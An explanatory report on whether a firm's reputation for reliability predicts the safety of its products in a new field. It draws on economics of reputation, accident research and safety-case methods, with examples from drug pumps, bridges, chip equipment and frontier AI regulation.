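# Does a firm's reputation for reliability predict its safety in a new technology?

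## What a reliability reputation is, and what it would have to predict

A firm has a reputation for reliability when people outside it believe its products work dependably. Firms with such reputations have often moved into new technologies in which a failure can kill. A chemical company and a boiler maker went into nuclear power, a reactor builder sold radiation therapy machines, and a seat-belt maker sold airbags. Each time, regulators and customers had to decide how much weight to give the firm's old record, usually before the new field had much of a record. They now face the same problem with frontier AI, the most capable general-purpose AI models of the day.

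Suppose nobody has yet sold a software-controlled pump that feeds drugs into a patient's vein, and two firms apply to a regulator to sell one. The first has made industrial pumps for sixty years, and every hospital engineer knows its name. The second opened three years ago. Their test results look about the same. Should the regulator ask less of the famous firm, approve it sooner, or watch it less closely afterwards?

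In this report, an incumbent is a firm, like the pump maker, that has a long record in an established industry before it enters the new field. A newcomer is a firm with no such record. Both labels describe a firm when it enters, so a newcomer that grows large in the new field is still a newcomer. People who argue about AI policy often use "incumbent" for the AI companies that are already big, as Stan (2026) does in *A secret AI review framework is an incumbent advantage*. Some of those companies had no business before AI, so they are newcomers as defined here.

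### Reputation and track record

A firm's track record is how its past products performed, as shown by failures, recalls and accidents. Its reputation is what outsiders believe about its quality. The regulator wants the record but often has only the reputation, which may be vaguer than it seems. A famous name can mean only that many people have heard of the firm or think well of it in general, not that they believe its products work.

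Reputation also lags behind changes in quality. *How Does Objective Quality Affect Perceived Quality?* (Mitra and Golder, 2006) measured the lag for 241 consumer products in 46 categories over 12 years. It compared test ratings from the magazine *Consumer Reports* with a yearly survey in which more than 30,000 people scored products from zero to ten. When a product's tested quality changed, only about a fifth of the eventual shift in opinion came in the first year, and opinion took about six years to catch up fully.

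Mitra and Golder found that, on average, customers noticed a decline in quality faster than an improvement. Customers rewarded high-reputation brands three years sooner than other brands for getting better, and penalised them one year later for getting worse. When quality fell at a high-reputation brand, customers' opinion of it did not change significantly that year or the next.

The six-year figure probably does not apply to drug pumps, because the study looked at shoppers judging household goods, and its measure of "quality" covered things like a computer's processing speed as well as its reliability. A regulator can also demand files that no shopper sees. Still, the asymmetry is a problem for anyone who wants to rely on a famous name, since a famous firm in decline is the one most likely to have an out-of-date reputation.

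### Reliability and safety

Reliability and safety are different properties, so even an up-to-date reputation for reliability would not be a reputation for safety. *Beyond Normal Accidents and High Reliability Organizations* (Dulac, Marais and Leveson, 2011) defines reliability as the probability that a component satisfies its specified requirements over time and under given conditions. Safety is freedom from unacceptable harm, which depends on what happens to people rather than on whether a component meets its specification.

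Suppose the famous firm's drug pump is specified to resume after a power cut at the last rate a nurse entered. It does so every time, in thousands of tests and then on the wards. One night the power fails while a nurse is replacing an empty bag with a bag of a much stronger drug. The power comes back before the nurse has entered a new rate, so the pump resumes at the old one and the patient gets an overdose. No part broke, and the software did what its programmers intended. The pump is perfectly reliable by the engineers' definition, but it will injure the next patient in the same circumstances. A less reliable pump that sometimes failed to restart, and sounded an alarm instead, would injure fewer patients in those circumstances.

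Real accidents have happened even though the software worked as specified. As the Mars Polar Lander descended in 1999, its landing legs unfolded and produced spurious signals. The onboard software interpreted these as a touchdown, as its engineers had been told such signals would mean, and shut the engines down too early. Dulac and colleagues point out that the legs and the software both performed correctly, yet the spacecraft crashed. Slides from a talk by Leveson, on the site of the computing association USENIX, describe lithium battery fires on the Boeing 787 in which a shutdown of various electronics also disabled the ventilation. The crew could not redirect smoke out of the cabin, even though the software had met all its requirements.

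In an old industry, a firm that meets its specifications is usually also making something safe, because decades of accidents have taught engineers what a specification must contain. In a new field, nobody knows this fully yet. Sixty years of making dependable industrial pumps is good evidence that a firm can build to a specification, but weaker evidence that it will notice what the specification for a drug pump has left out. Leveson and Turner (1993) made a similar point about software in *An Investigation of the Therac-25 Accidents*, a study of a radiation therapy machine. They warned that engineers assume well-used code will be safe in a new machine, when safety is a quality of the whole system.

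### Three questions about a name

People who disagree about what a name is worth are often answering different questions.

1. Are incumbents safer than newcomers in a new field?
2. Does reputation add anything to direct evidence about the product?
3. Does relying on reputation make outcomes better or worse?

Some invented figures show how the answers can differ. Suppose 1 in 100 drug pump designs from incumbents is dangerous, against 3 in 100 from newcomers. A regulator with no other information should then prefer incumbents, whatever the reason they are safer, such as better engineers, more money or more to lose.

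The regulator might also have a test that passes every safe design and catches 90% of dangerous ones, whoever made them. Among the designs that pass, about 0.1% of the incumbents' and 0.3% of the newcomers' would be dangerous. A newcomer's design would still be three times as likely to be dangerous, but the gap would shrink from two percentage points to about 0.2. Reputation therefore adds most where the direct evidence is poor.

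Relying on a firm's reputation also changes what the regulator does. If the regulator waives the test for incumbents, 1% of their approved designs are dangerous, compared with 0.3% of the newcomers', even though the incumbents' designs were three times safer before testing. Trust can also help. A regulator with few inspectors might use the time it saves on the famous firm to check a riskier one, and patients might be safer overall. Which of these happens depends on how regulators and customers behave, so data on the firms' engineering can't settle it.

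### Why famous accidents cannot show who is safer

Listing well-known disasters and who caused them is a poor way to judge whether incumbents are safer, because the list contains only cases that ended badly. *How the Cases You Choose Affect the Answers You Get* (Geddes, 1990) explains this mistake with an example from the study of economic development. Scholars had looked at a handful of fast-growing countries (Taiwan, South Korea, Singapore, Brazil and Mexico), seen that all their governments kept tight control over labour, and concluded that repressing labour helps an economy grow.

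Geddes scored labour repression from 1 to 4 in a much wider set of developing countries and compared the scores with growth in income per head from 1960 to 1982. Repression accounted for about 7% of the variation in growth, and the slope was slightly negative. Slow-growing countries repressed labour as often as fast-growing ones did, so the pattern that had persuaded others was missing from the wider sample. Geddes did not conclude that repression has no effect, since a comparison of two variables cannot rule one out. Choosing countries by a trait correlated with growth was also misleading. Within East Asia, where growth was unusually high, repression appeared to account for 56% of the variation.

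A list of disasters at famous firms leaves out the famous firms that entered a new field and hurt nobody, and most of the obscure firms that hurt somebody and were forgotten. Suppose 40 famous incumbents and 160 obscure newcomers enter a field, and 4 of the incumbents and 32 of the newcomers cause a fatal accident. That is 10% of the incumbents and 20% of the newcomers. If newspapers cover all 4 of the incumbents' accidents but only 4 of the newcomers', incumbents will account for half of the reported accidents despite being a fifth of the entrants, and a reader will conclude that famous firms are unusually dangerous.

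Size has the same effect, because large old firms make more products. Suppose each product independently has a 2% chance of a fatal design fault. A firm with one product then has a 2% chance of a disaster, while a firm with fifty products and equally careful engineers has a chance of 1 − 0.98^50, or about 64%, of at least one.

Lists of admired firms can mislead in the opposite direction because they include only firms that survived, leaving out any careless firm that went bankrupt after its first accident. Accident reports are still useful because, unlike accident rates, they can show step by step how a firm's old habits led to a new kind of harm, though they can't show how often this happens.

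### What a fair comparison needs

To find out whether incumbents are safer, a researcher has to compare firms in the same field, over the same period, with the same exposure.

Comparing firms in the same field means comparing a newcomer's drug pump with other drug pumps, not with sixty years of industrial pumps. The period matters because early versions of a technology are often the most dangerous, and a firm that enters late can learn from earlier accidents at other firms. Exposure is the amount of use in which harm could have occurred, such as miles, flights or hours attached to a patient.

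Researchers have sometimes measured exposure loosely. Under one early definition, an organisation counted as a "high reliability organisation" if it could have failed catastrophically tens of thousands of times and did not. Dulac and colleagues object that almost any hazardous operation would qualify, since one can imagine a failure at every second of the day. They prefer to compare accident rates for a particular activity over a common operating period. By that measure, landings on aircraft carriers, a standard example of high reliability, have a relatively high accident rate. *The Empirics of Learning from Failure* lists earlier studies that handled exposure better, measuring railroads by accident cost per operating mile and airlines by accidents and incidents per 100,000 departures.

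Regulators themselves may lack the figures. The *Standing General Order on Crash Reporting*, issued by the US National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), requires companies to report certain crashes that involve automated driving, but not how many vehicles they run or how far those vehicles travel. A company with more reported crashes may therefore only have done more driving. When NHTSA first released the data, it said they could not be used to compare the safety of manufacturers. A company whose cars transmit crash data automatically also learns of more crashes than one that relies on customer complaints, so better monitoring can make a company look less safe. A fair comparison therefore also needs firms that are about equally likely to detect and report harm.

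Even good data may include too few injuries to show which firm is safer. Suppose the incumbent's drug pumps cause 12 serious injuries in 6 million patient-hours and the newcomer's cause 3 in 500,000. The incumbent has four times as many injuries, but its rate is lower, at 2 per million hours compared with the newcomer's 6. With only three injuries, however, the 95% confidence interval for the newcomer's underlying rate runs from about 1.2 to 17.5 per million, so the newcomer may still be the safer of the two. New fields have short histories, and the regulator has to decide before there is enough data to help.

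### Frontier AI and the three views

With frontier AI, the regulator has even less to go on than with the pump. The models are general-purpose, so no specification lists everything they may do. The AI Security Institute's *Frontier AI Trends report factsheet* (2025) describes British government tests in areas as varied as cyber security, help with biology and chemistry, and autonomous behaviour. Governments also depend heavily on the developers' own work. *Trust but Verify* (Singer and colleagues, 2026) describes California's frontier AI law as leaving companies to design their own risk management and disclose the evidence behind it, while government bodies verify their claims. A federal order of June 2026 asks companies to give the US government up to 30 days to assess a model before release (Cameron, 2026, *Trump's new AI executive order drastically shifts the administration's stance*).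 The law firm Pillsbury noted that the order expressly creates no mandatory licensing, but *The Many Open Questions* (Conner, 2026) calls the result de facto licensing, under a framework the administration had not published by October. Checking the finished model also comes too late to prevent some harms. *It's Time to Regulate the AI Development Process* (MacCarthy and Beier, 2026) describes badly designed experiments with unreleased models that summer, which led to cyberattacks on the AI company Hugging Face and on government websites in Australia and the United States. If a model can do damage before there is a product to test, a regulator has to judge the developer as well as the model.

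People hold three main views on how much a firm's reputation for reliability should count. Some think a good record carries over, because the skills, habits and incentives that made the old products dependable will also make the new ones safer. Others think it misleads, because it makes the firm and its overseers confident about hazards that neither has met before. Still others would ignore reputation and judge the work itself. The Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026) takes a similar position, arguing that nobody should accept high-stakes AI outputs entirely on "institutional faith" instead of evidence they can verify.

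## The view that a good record carries over

People who would trust the famous pump maker with a drug pump argue mainly that the firm has more to lose from a careless product than a newcomer does, and that it probably knows more about making things that work. They add that it has more money and time to get the product right.

### A name as a bond

Klein and Leffler (1981), in *The Role of Market Forces in Assuring Contractual Performance*, asked what could make a firm keep its promises about quality if no court would enforce them. They assumed that managers care only about wealth. Such managers will still keep their promises if the firm earns a steady profit that it would lose after selling a bad product. The money the firm has sunk into its name, through advertising for example, works like collateral that it forfeits if it cheats.

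The threat of losing angry customers doesn't by itself keep a firm honest. Klein and Leffler concluded that a firm whose price only just covers its costs would cheat even if every customer found out immediately, because it loses nothing when they leave.

If one bad product would make customers buy less of everything a firm sells, a firm with many products has more to lose and so more reason to make each one reliable. The sixty-year-old pump maker could then lose all its industrial customers, while the three-year-old firm has only the drug pump to lose.

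A simple condition captures the argument. Let V be the value of the firm's name, s the share of that value it would lose after a visible failure, p the added chance of such a failure if it cuts corners, and c the money it saves by cutting them. Care pays when

p × s × V > c

Suppose either firm could save $100 million by skipping some tests.

| Case | V | s | p | Expected loss | Saving | Does care pay? |
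|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Famous firm | $50 billion | 10% | 5% | $250 million | $100 million | Yes |
| Newcomer | $1 billion | 10% | 5% | $5 million | $100 million | No |
| Famous firm, smaller added risk | $50 billion | 10% | 1% | $50 million | $100 million | No |

A visible failure would take $100 million off the value of the newcomer's name. The tests cost that much too, so the newcomer gains nothing by running them, even if skipping them makes a failure certain. The famous firm has $5 billion at stake, so testing pays once the added risk from skipping the tests exceeds 2%. But its managers will decide based on the risk they believe they are taking. If the true figure is 5% and they think it is 1%, they will skip the tests.

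The famous firm has a stronger incentive to be careful only if much of its name's value comes from products other than the drug pump, and a bad pump would damage those products too. Its size alone isn't enough. If the saving from taking less care grows with sales, the newcomer would save only $2 million against an expected loss of $5 million, so it would also do better to be careful.

### Putting an old name on a new product

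Cabral's *Stretching firm and brand reputation* (2000) gives the example of Canon, which was known for cameras when it began selling photocopiers in the mid-1970s. The name helped sell the copiers, but a bad copier would have made people think less of Canon's cameras.

In Cabral's model, each firm has a fixed level of quality that applies to everything it makes, and only the firm knows that level. Among firms with equally good reputations, the better ones put their existing name on a new product because they expect it to perform well and strengthen the name. The worse ones launch it under a new name. Customers can therefore learn something about the pump maker's quality from its choice to use its own name.

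How much buyers learn from a firm's name depends on which business is more profitable. If the old products bring in most of the profit, a firm with a strong name will risk it on the new product only if the firm's quality is very high. If the new product is much more profitable, even a lower-quality firm gains from exploiting a strong name. The pump maker's name should therefore reassure a hospital more while drug pumps are a sideline than once they are the company's main business.

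An earlier model by Birger Wernerfelt, from 1988, explicitly treated using an old name as posting a bond. It assumed that using an existing name costs more than creating a new one, so only a firm with a good product would do it. In *On Brand Extension as a Signal of Product Quality* (2012), Wernerfelt admitted never having liked that assumption. Marketers commonly say that an existing name is cheaper, and Sridhar Moorthy had found that it is hard for the name to signal quality if that is true. Wernerfelt replied that the old product bears hidden costs, because it takes on risk and loses some freedom over pricing. Wernerfelt also said that, in conversations over 25 years, marketing managers had very often described their intentions in ways that only signalling seemed to explain. Those conversations are evidence of what managers want customers to believe, but weak evidence of whether the products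 deserve it.

Cabral's result also requires quality to be correlated across a firm's products, which is the point in dispute. That is plausible for Canon if good cameras and good copiers take similar skills. But if a safe drug pump takes different skills from a dependable industrial pump, a hospital can infer from the name only that the firm is confident.

There is better evidence that a failure can spread from one product to another. Cabral cites research showing that reports of sudden acceleration in the Audi 5000 in 1986 also reduced demand for the Audi Quattro, and that drug recalls lowered manufacturers' share prices by more than the lost profits from the drugs could explain. Rasmusen (2016) describes a study in which a failed new product reduced purchases by people who already bought the parent brand.

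But the Audi customers were choosing between similar products. A factory manager who has bought the same industrial pumps for twenty years may keep buying them despite an accident in a hospital. One study that Cabral cites found only a small effect even between toothpaste and toothbrushes. The further the new field is from the old one, the smaller s is likely to be, and the less of its old reputation the firm risks.

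### What a name is worth in practice

Jovanovic (2020), in *Product Recalls and Firm Reputation*, estimated that reputation made up about 8.3% of firm value in the US transportation equipment industry from 1978 to 2007, measured against the book value of the firms' capital.

Nobody can observe the value of a reputation directly, so Jovanovic inferred it from two kinds of data. The first was 48,000 government records of car recalls, which included each product's age when it was recalled. The recall rate fell as products got older. The second was earlier research on share prices, which had found that shareholders lost several times the direct cost of a recall. Jovanovic made one set of estimates assuming an average loss of six times the direct cost and another assuming twelve times.

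Jovanovic then fitted a model in which customers see recalls but not how much care a firm takes. A recall reduces the firm's value to that of a new entrant. As time passes without another recall, the firm's reputation recovers, so it has more to lose and takes more care. In the model, this is why the recall rate falls. The model also fits evidence that reputable carmakers lose more sales after a recall.

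Because a recall in this model destroys the firm's whole reputation, the estimate is a rough value for s × V. A firm with $50 billion of capital would have about $4.15 billion at stake. If cutting corners raised the chance of a recall by 5 percentage points, the expected loss would be about $208 million, so spending $100 million on care would be worthwhile.

The estimates also suggest that reputation gives firms a weak incentive to take care compared with what would be best for customers. Jovanovic calculated that consumers got only 26% of the benefit they would have had if contracts could specify how much care a firm took. Taxing each recall at 55% to 60% of a firm's average value, with a subsidy to keep firms in business, would cut recalls by 80% to 90%. These figures depend heavily on how the cost of taking care rises, which Jovanovic had to assume.

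Jovanovic acknowledges that the data could have other explanations. Recalls might become rarer because firms find the obvious defects first, and share prices might fall because investors expect more recalls to follow. If these factors explain much of the pattern, reputation is worth less than 8.3% and firms have less reason to protect it.

### When the bond fails

A firm can't lose its reputation over harm that nobody notices. In *Premiums for High Quality Products as Rents to Reputation*, Shapiro (1980) worked out how much extra customers must pay for a good product to stop a firm from "milking" its reputation by selling them a bad one.

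Suppose a firm sells one pump a year. A good pump costs $1,000 to make and a bad one costs $600, and the interest rate is 5%. If the price is $1,020, the firm earns $20 a year by making good pumps forever, which is worth $420 today. It could instead sell one bad pump for $1,020, earn $420 at once, and lose its customers. The two choices are worth the same, so $20 is the smallest premium that keeps the firm honest. In general, this minimum premium is the interest rate multiplied by the saving from poor quality.

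Now suppose that customers have a 90% chance each year of failing to notice the poor quality. Cheating lasts longer on average, and the necessary premium rises tenfold, to $200. Shapiro gave a product's safety features as an example of something buyers find hard to judge even after buying it. Reputation is therefore a better guarantee that a pump will start every morning than that it will not injure one patient in 100,000.

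Delay weakens the bond in the same way. In the first row of the table, the famous firm expected to lose $250 million by cutting corners. If that loss came twenty years later, it would be worth about $94 million today at 5% interest, less than the $100 million saving. The managers responsible may also have retired by then. If the harm is immediate but investigators can trace only one failure in three to the firm, the expected loss falls to about $83 million, which is also less than the saving.

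The bond also fails when the possible harm is greater than the value of everything the firm owns. Shavell (2005) showed that people whose assets are smaller than the harm they might cause take part in risky activities too often and with too little care. He modelled individuals but expected many of the conclusions to hold for firms.

Suppose a company worth $100 billion, including the value of its reputation, can spend $2 billion to remove a 1% chance of an accident that would do $1 trillion of damage. The expected damage is $10 billion, so the spending would be worthwhile for society. But the owners can lose at most $100 billion, so their expected loss is only $1 billion and they would be better off taking the risk. An incumbent will usually have more to lose than a newcomer, but a large enough disaster would do more damage than either could lose. Klein and Leffler accepted that government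 standards may work better than reputation where cheating is very profitable and contracts are costly to write and enforce.

### Skills from the old field

The second argument for carry-over is about ability. A firm that has made pumps for sixty years knows how seals wear out, which suppliers to distrust and how to investigate a returned unit. Some of this knowledge should be useful in a hospital, much as DuPont, a chemical company, drew on its engineering experience when it built plutonium reactors at Hanford during the Second World War.

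Klepper and Simons (2000), in *Dominance by birthright*, provide some of the best evidence that experience can carry over. They collected data on the experience of all US radio manufacturers and on the survival and innovation of every firm that entered the US television set industry. Firms with more experience in radio were more likely to start making televisions. After entering, they innovated more, won larger market shares and survived longer. Former radio makers came to dominate the industry.

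The study includes the entrants that failed, so it avoids looking only at famous winners. It does not show why the experienced firms did better. Making radios may have taught them useful skills, or good firms may have lasted longer in radio and then done well in television for the same reasons. Either way, experience would be a useful sign of ability.

The bigger problem for a regulator is that Klepper and Simons measured commercial success, not safety. A manufacturer whose televisions have a poor picture soon hears about it and has to fix the problem to stay in business. If one set in 100,000 catches fire, most customers will never know, and the firm might survive for decades without fixing it. Its success would show that it could design, make and sell televisions, but not that it was good at finding rare dangers.

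Television was also closely related to radio, because firms in the two industries faced similar organisational problems. The results are therefore more encouraging for an incumbent whose new product resembles its old one than for one whose new product differs more.

### Money and time

Even if its old skills are of little use, an incumbent can usually afford more testing than a new firm. To show with 95% confidence that a pump fails dangerously less than once in 100,000 uses, a firm needs about 300,000 test uses without a dangerous failure. At $100 each, these would cost $30 million. A large manufacturer could pay that out of a year's profits, but a three-year-old firm might not be able to raise it.

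An incumbent can also pay more compensation if something goes wrong. This matters to injured patients, and it gives the firm a reason to be careful, because a court can take more from it.

Finally, an incumbent can delay a launch. If its engineers find a fault a month beforehand, sales of industrial pumps will pay their wages while they fix it. A newcomer with two months of cash left may have to choose between selling the pump as it is and closing. Klein and Leffler showed that no price premium will keep a firm honest if everyone knows when it will stop trading, because in its last period it has no future sales to protect. A newcomer about to run out of money is in much the same position, as is an old firm near bankruptcy.

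These resources make the drug pump safer only if the incumbent commits them to it. A large company can put a risky product into a subsidiary with few assets and a different name, which protects the parent's money and reputation if patients die. A regulator who wants to count the parent's record in the pump's favour should check whether the parent has put its own name on the pump and accepted liability for any harm it causes.

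## The view that a good record misleads

Some people think the pump maker's sixty-year record of reliability could make it more dangerous in a hospital. They can think this without believing the firm is careless or short of money. They make four claims, about the firm's skills, attention, culture and reputation, and a regulator could accept any one without the others.

### Skill is specific

Henderson and Clark (1990), in *Architectural Innovation*, argued that established firms often do badly when a new product uses the kinds of parts they already make well. For example, industrial pumps and drug pumps both have motors, seals and controllers, so a firm that makes these parts well seems nearly able to make a good drug pump.

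They distinguished knowledge of a product's components from knowledge of how the components work together, which they called architectural knowledge. An architectural innovation changes the links between components but leaves the components themselves mostly unchanged. A portable fan would be an architectural innovation for a maker of large ceiling fans. It still has a blade, a motor and a control system, but the smaller housing changes how they affect each other.

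A firm's architectural knowledge is largely in how it organises work. The motor and blade designers meet weekly because their parts affect each other. The controller designers have learned that they need to know the motor's torque but not its materials, so they ignore news about materials. These habits save time while the design is stable. After it changes, the same people keep holding the same meetings, and they may not discover they are discussing the wrong things until something fails. A switch from fans to central air conditioning would be less deceptive, because everyone could see the firm needed new skills.

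Henderson and Clark tested the idea on photolithographic aligners, the machines that transfer circuit patterns onto silicon wafers. They collected cost and sales data for every development project from 1962 to 1986 and interviewed more than a hundred people. The core technology hardly changed in that time, but the links between components changed in four waves, and each time a new entrant took the lead. Perkin-Elmer had 78% of sales in one generation of machines and 10% in the next, which GCA led with 55%. In the generation after that, GCA had 12% and Nikon had 70%.

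A smaller company, Kasper, supplied about half the market for contact aligners in 1973. These machines press a patterned mask against the wafer, which can damage both. Kasper was the first to offer a version that could also hold the mask slightly above the wafer, but it treated this as a routine modification. The mechanism that set the gap had barely mattered in the old machine, but now it had to hold the mask at exactly the right height, and it wasn't accurate enough. When customers complained, Kasper blamed errors in the customers' processing, which had caused most of the trouble with its earlier machines. When Canon brought out a much better aligner, Kasper's engineers examined it and called it a copy of their own, because they didn't think the redesigned gap mechanism was important. Kasper left the industry in 1981, though management upheavals and manufacturing problems also contributed.

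Kasper's customers lost silicon wafers because of its mistake, but the same reasoning can lead to deaths. *Unsafe at any AUC* (Kroll, Smart and colleagues, 2026), a paper on what AI developers could learn from past disasters, mentions that Boeing cited a subsystem's performance on a military tanker as sufficient evidence for using it on the 737 MAX.

If skill is this specific, incumbents' drug pumps should fail more often than newcomers' pumps where familiar parts interact in unfamiliar ways. Finding no such difference over the same number of patient-hours would refute the claim.

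Even if the claim is right, newcomers lack the old skills as well as the new ones. Henderson and Clark accepted that much of what an established firm knows stays useful, and that entrants also have to learn the new architecture. Suppose a safe drug pump depends on 100 design decisions, 80 of which are the same as in an industrial pump. The incumbent gets those 80 right but, through overconfidence, gets a quarter of the other 20 wrong, making 5 mistakes. The newcomer has nothing to unlearn and gets only a tenth of its decisions wrong, but all 100 are new to it, so it makes 10 mistakes. If only 40 decisions carried over, the incumbent would make 15 mistakes and be more dangerous than the newcomer. Which firm is safer therefore depends on how much of the new field is new, which is hard to know in advance.

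The aligner study is also weaker evidence against incumbents than it first appears. Kasper had existed only since 1968, while Canon and Nikon, which each won one of the contests, were old optical companies with a long record of making cameras, a neighbouring industry. The study shows that success with one design can be a handicap with the next, but it gives a regulator little reason to prefer a three-year-old firm to a sixty-year-old one.

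### Success narrows attention

The second claim is that a long run of good results makes people stop looking for danger. Levitt and March (1988), in *Organizational Learning*, described one way this happens, which they called a competency trap. An organisation gets acceptable results from an inferior procedure, so it uses it more and gets better at it, and never practises the superior one enough for switching to seem worthwhile.

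Suppose that, after decades of practice, the pump maker finds 80% of design faults with its old inspection method. A newer method would find 95% with enough practice but finds only 60% the first time the firm tries it, so each short trial will favour the old method. A newcomer that is equally bad at both doesn't have this reason to avoid the better one. Levitt and March thought the trap less likely when the new procedure is much better or when people can learn it quickly. They also pointed out that specialising is an advantage if the familiar procedure is the best one.

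A good record is more misleading when accidents are rare, because the firm gets so little feedback. Levitt and March observed that an organisation that always succeeds will credit whatever routines it happens to follow. If careful firms have a 0.1% chance of a fatal accident each year and careless firms a 1% chance, then after twenty years about 98% of the careful firms will have had no accident, but so will about 82% of the careless ones. Most careless firms will therefore have two decades of apparent proof that their methods work.

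Engineers have found a similar pattern in bridges. Brady's *The 30 year failure cycle* describes a 1977 study in which Paul Sibly and Alastair Walker examined 143 structural accidents. They identified major bridge failures in 1847, 1879, 1907, 1940 and around 1970, each involving a well-established type of design. In each case, engineers had kept extending the type until a factor that had been minor in the early bridges became critical.

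The 1940 failure was the Tacoma Narrows suspension bridge. Wind had wrecked suspension bridges in the early nineteenth century, so John Roebling, who designed the Brooklyn Bridge, stiffened his decks with trusses and extra cables. This worked so well that later designers stopped worrying about wind and gradually left the stiffening out. The Tacoma Narrows deck weighed less than 6,000 pounds per foot, compared with 31,000 for the George Washington Bridge, and was more than twice as slender for its length. Other recent bridges had already moved in the wind, one of them dangerously. The designer followed accepted practice, and the bridge fell in a wind of 42 miles per hour.

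Past success can reassure regulators as well. Henry Petroski, an engineering professor writing in American Scientist (2004), recounts how a government inspector passed the Dee Bridge in 1846. The inspector disliked that type of bridge but virtually admitted approving it because so many similar bridges seemed to be working. The bridge collapsed the following year.

A researcher could test the claim that success narrows a firm's attention by looking at how firms handle near misses. The claim would be wrong if firms with long accident-free runs investigated near misses as thoroughly as firms that had just had an accident, and kept their safety margins as wide.

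Sibly and Walker's pattern cannot settle this because, like any list of disasters, it leaves out the designs that engineers stretched safely. Petroski forecast a major failure around 2000, most likely of a cable-stayed bridge, a type whose spans were growing quickly, but no cable-stayed bridge collapsed. He then counted toward the forecast two new footbridges, in London and Paris, which had closed because they swayed under pedestrians. After a bridge in Minneapolis fell in 2007, he told Discover that 2007 "might still be in the range", though he later excluded that collapse because undersized plates had caused it. A forecast this flexible is hard to prove wrong. Sibly and Walker thought the thirty-year interval might be a coincidence.

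The cable-stayed bridges are also evidence against the claim. The type's record of success did not stop engineers from fitting dampers when the cables began to vibrate, though Petroski warned that the dampers might lead to new overconfidence.

The pattern doesn't clearly favour newcomers either. The historian James Sutherland, whom Petroski quotes, blamed the Dee collapse on a misconception that many of the most distinguished engineers of the day shared. A new firm that hired from the same profession would probably have shared it. Petroski's chapter *Historic Bridge Failures and Caveats for Future Designs* (2012) adds that new types of bridge tend to succeed because their designers take little for granted. By that reasoning, the pump maker might be careful with its first drug pump but grow careless by its fifth.

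### Culture cannot be installed

The pump maker might hope to pass on its safety culture, the shared habits that determine whether people raise, hear and act on signs of danger. Suppose it opens a medical division in another city, hires 200 people and gives them the company manual, which lets anyone stop production. Workers at the old factory believe in this rule because they remember a colleague who stopped the line and was promoted, but the new staff have only the manual to go on.

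Kroll and colleagues warn that engineers cannot install a safety culture as they would an operating system. A safety culture may let a junior pilot overrule a senior one, but the junior's decision will stand only if the organisation has already accepted that it will sometimes take a short-term loss to avoid a catastrophe. They draw on *Taming Prometheus*, Silbey's (2009) review of research on safety culture. Silbey argued that culture emerges from what people do every day, including their conflicts and differences in power, so managers cannot reliably engineer its effects.

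One of Silbey's examples is the oil company BP. In 2005 an accident at its refinery in Texas City killed 15 people and injured more than 170. BP's interviews and surveys showed that attitudes to safety varied significantly between and within its five US refineries. Its injury figures had been improving, but they mostly reflected mishaps such as slips and falls. BP wrongly took them as a sign that it was also controlling the dangers in the design and running of its plants.

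As Silbey stressed, attitudes are a poor measure of safety, so the surveys can't show which refinery was most dangerous, but they show that one owner's sites can differ widely. Silbey also found no good evidence of a culture common to high reliability organisations. One study of two nuclear plants found that they pursued reliability in quite different ways.

On this view, a parent firm's good safety record will do little to predict the safety of a new division with mostly new staff. The view would be false if such divisions were regularly safer than similar divisions of other firms with the same equipment and budget.

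People who expect some carry-over can answer that a firm can transfer useful practices even if it can't transfer a culture. Kroll and colleagues report that some kinds of team training substantially improve safety. They also describe site reliability engineering, which large technology companies use to keep online services running. Managers agree beforehand how much failure they will tolerate, and engineers can delay new features once a service exceeds the limit. Managers can usually overrule them, but the process is deliberately difficult and requires a review afterwards. An incumbent could give its medical division a rule like this on the first day, along with experienced staff to defend it. A newcomer can't install a culture either, and has no older division to borrow staff from.

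But this example concerns reliability, and companies already have a strong interest in avoiding downtime. Kroll and colleagues think outside pressure, such as regulation, may be necessary where safety conflicts with a firm's interests. A regulator should therefore ask who in the new division can stop a launch, and whether anyone has done so.

### A name can outlive the organisation

The last claim is that a firm's name can outlast whatever earned its reputation. A company can change its owners, close its best factory and lose its most experienced engineers while keeping its name. If 8% of the staff leave each year, and everyone is equally likely to go, only about 19% of the people who earned the reputation will still be there after twenty years. Outsourcing can change a firm faster. Silbey cites research that found more safety violations, accidents and product defects when firms used outside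 contractors. Buyers may then take years to notice the change, as they did in Mitra and Golder's study of consumer goods.

A firm's name would still be a good guide to its safety if accident rates stayed about the same after takeovers, mass departures of staff and outsourcing. A study to test this would have to follow firms long enough to record rare failures.

The main objection is that a firm's reliability doesn't depend only on its current staff. Levitt and March argued that organisations turn experience into routines, which can survive considerable turnover. An engineer who joined the pump maker last month may follow a testing rule that someone wrote after an accident in 1974, and benefit from it without having heard of the accident.

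But Levitt and March also noted that routines preserve the lesson without the history, so the engineer may not know when the rule stops applying. Henderson and Clark give an example from the 1970s, when a carmaker used its traditional methods to design a bonnet in a new, stronger steel. In tests, the bonnet shook with the vibrations of the engine. The methods had always worked with ordinary steel, but nobody at the company knew exactly why. Similarly, Sibly and Walker suspected that the bridges failed because engineers had forgotten the reasons for their design methods and the limits within which they were valid.

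A regulator can reduce the risk of relying on an outdated reputation by giving more weight to the firm's last five years than to the previous fifty-five, and by checking whether the people and factories responsible for that recent record will make the drug pump.

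## The view that the work should be judged, not the name

The pump maker's record may be a good guide to the safety of its hospital pump or a misleading one, and a regulator who knows only the firm's name can't tell which. Many safety engineers would therefore ask for evidence about the pump itself and about working practices that an inspector can check. They would ask the three-year-old firm for the same. The old record could still count, but the pump maker would have to show why it applies.

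### What a safety case contains

Engineers often present this evidence as a safety case. *A Methodology for Safety Case Development* (Bishop and Bloomfield, 1998) defines a safety case as written evidence, linked by a sound and persuasive argument, that a system is safe enough "for a given application in a given environment". The setting matters for an incumbent because a pump that is safe enough in a paper mill may not be safe enough on a hospital ward.

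A safety case consists of claims about a system, evidence for those claims, and arguments for why the evidence supports them. The evidence can include facts, assumptions or smaller claims with arguments of their own. An argument might be a proof, a statistical calculation or something looser, such as an appeal to the skill of the staff.

Suppose the firm has redesigned the pump that used to resume at its old rate after a power cut. Part of its safety case might look like this.

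| Part | Example |
|---|---|
| Claim | After a power cut, the pump delivers no drug until a nurse has confirmed the rate. |
| Argument | The pump always restarts with its motor off, and only the confirm button can turn the motor on. |
| Evidence | Engineers checked every path through the start-up code and cut the power 5,000 times, including 500 times during a bag change. |
| Assumption | Nurses read the rate on the screen before they press the button. |

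The assumption looks weakest, because a tired nurse may press the button without reading the screen. The regulator could ask for a trial on a night shift, or for a scanner that checks the label on the bag. A reputation doesn't give the regulator anything this specific to challenge.

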